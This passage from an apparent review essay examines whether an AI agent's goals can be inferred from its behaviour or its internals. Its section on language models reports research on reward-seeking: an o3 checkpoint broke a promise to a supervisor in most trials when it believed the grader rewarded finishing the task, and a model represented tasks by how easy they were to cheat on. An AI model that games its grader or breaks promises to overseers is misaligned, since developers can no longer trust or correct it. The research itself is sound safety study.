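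The difference was larger for agents that made mistakes. When the agent acted randomly 10% of the time and optimally otherwise, the true reward scored 2.4 and the fitted reward 26.1. This is likely because the behaviour model assumed a soft-optimal agent, which rarely makes a serious mistake, while this agent was as likely to step toward the cliff as to make a harmless detour. The reward that predicted best therefore partly made up for this error, so it wouldn't be safe to read it as the agent's goal.

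The MEG score also depends on what the reward can refer to. Any agent that never acts randomly gets the maximum score for a reward on its own actions, the same kind of reward as the bottle cap's. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say there would be little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes. MEG also covers only the situations in which someone observed the agent. In CoinRun's training levels, it couldn't distinguish pursuing the coin from pursuing the end of the level.

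### Language models and their graders

A language model faces a similar ambiguity in training. An automated grader scores its answers, and as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, a model that does what they intended behaves just like one that does whatever the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two by changing what the model believes about the grader:

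1. They generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, which describe a world where the grader prefers one behaviour and the users or developers prefer the opposite.
2. They fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
3. They give both copies the same tasks and measure how far their behaviour differs.

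An earlier version, in which the documents described only one party's preference, didn't work. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law favoured a certain coding style. It reasoned that the leadership would want to follow EU law, so it adopted the style. Describing two parties with opposing preferences rules out this explanation.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models whose target they had chosen, much as in a known-reward test. They trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the intended target each time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over them. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model's training, since the original model already leaned toward the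 grader. That is plausible, but it means the intended target was not a reliable standard for checking the method's results, even though the researchers had chosen it.

They then tested checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but it needs the tool to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise. In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference to the grader's.

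| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint mostly did what it believed the grader wanted, even against the leadership's wishes. On coding style, the model's sensitivity to the grader also rose during training, averaged over 14 sets of tasks, while its behavior in conflicts between other parties changed comparatively little.

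This is good evidence that the behaviour depended on beliefs about the grader, but it comes from one training run and mostly short coding tasks. Fine-tuning may also have changed the models in other ways. With an unfamiliar model, a small difference could just mean the documents had little effect.

The result is a problem for the methods that recover a reward from a language model's outputs. They return a fixed score for each response, but if a model pursues whatever the grader rewards, the best response changes with the model's beliefs about the grader. To recover that goal, a method would also have to infer what the model believes, as inverse rational control does for simulated animals, and observe the model under different beliefs.

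### Is a good prediction enough?

Some philosophers would say that if a reward predicts behaviour across a wide range of situations, we need no further explanation. Daniel Dennett argued that we can attribute goals and beliefs to a system whenever this helps us predict what it will do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believes that cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps us anticipate how bears will respond to a warmer climate, whatever is happening in their heads. Ng and Russell valued rewards for a related reason. They thought a reward function often describes behaviour much more concisely than a policy does, as Rawat and Rust note. On the view that prediction is enough, "go right" is the CoinRun agent's goal.

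*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or from a network's internal states.

Dennett's approach is convincing where a reward has already passed tests in many different situations, but it helps less in situations nobody has tried. For example, "go right" and "go to the wall" made the same predictions about CoinRun agents until someone let the agents through the wall.

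Even knowing an agent's correct reward may not be enough to predict what it will do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to give patients the best chance of a good outcome. It knows exactly how well each treatment works for its current patients, 40% of whom have a certain blood pressure. It must now treat patients taking a drug that gives them all this blood pressure. Among the 40%, the AI knows that the second treatment does better, which adds 0.2 to that treatment's overall success rate. It has never seen how the other 60% respond at this blood pressure, so its beliefs about them could shift the difference by up to 0.6 either way. The AI might therefore think the second treatment is anything from 0.4 worse to 0.8 better. An observer who knows its goal and has seen all its past decisions still can't tell which treatment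 it will choose.

### Comparing rewards with what is inside the network

Examining the network's internals might settle such questions before the new situation arises, but very few studies compare an inferred reward with the internal activations of the agent it describes. *IR³* uses a sparse autoencoder and Michaud and colleagues use pixel maps, but both study a reward network that is separate from the agent.

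*Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (Marks, Abdullah and colleagues, 2023) is the closest match, but it compares a known reward with a tuned model's activations and doesn't infer a reward from the model's behaviour. In one experiment, the researchers tuned small language models to write positive text, using a reward that added up sentiment ratings for individual words. They then took sets of sentences such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful", and measured how far the activations for the positive and negative words were from those for the neutral word. They trained a second network, called a probe, to predict these distances from the activations, and compared its predictions with the true reward.

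Agreement between the two would be only weak evidence that the model has a goal. The researchers supplied the plus or minus sign of each distance, so the probe learned partly from their labels. Language models also need to distinguish praise from criticism to predict ordinary text, so a model can represent sentiment without pursuing it.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for a language model's beliefs instead of its rewards. They told the model to reach a goal square in a grid, then used a probe to decode a map of the grid from its activations. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% were right on the decoded map, which suggests that the model often had the right goal but an inaccurate map. But any inaccurate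 map would make some bad moves look good, and slightly more of the moves overall, about 87%, were optimal on the real grid. Changing the activations at a single layer had no effect on the model's choices, so it is uncertain whether the model uses the information the probe found.

*NeuRL* (2022) links IRL to neural activity in rats. It learns a reward as a function of the recorded activity and uses that reward to predict what the rats do. Because the recordings are an input to the inference, they can't also serve as an independent check on the result.

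Intervening on a network's internal representations gives stronger evidence of what it pursues. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Fable 5 internally represented tasks differently depending on how easy they were to cheat on, and that this difference grew during training. When the researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. The model was therefore using that representation, but nobody had inferred a reward from its behaviour to compare with it.
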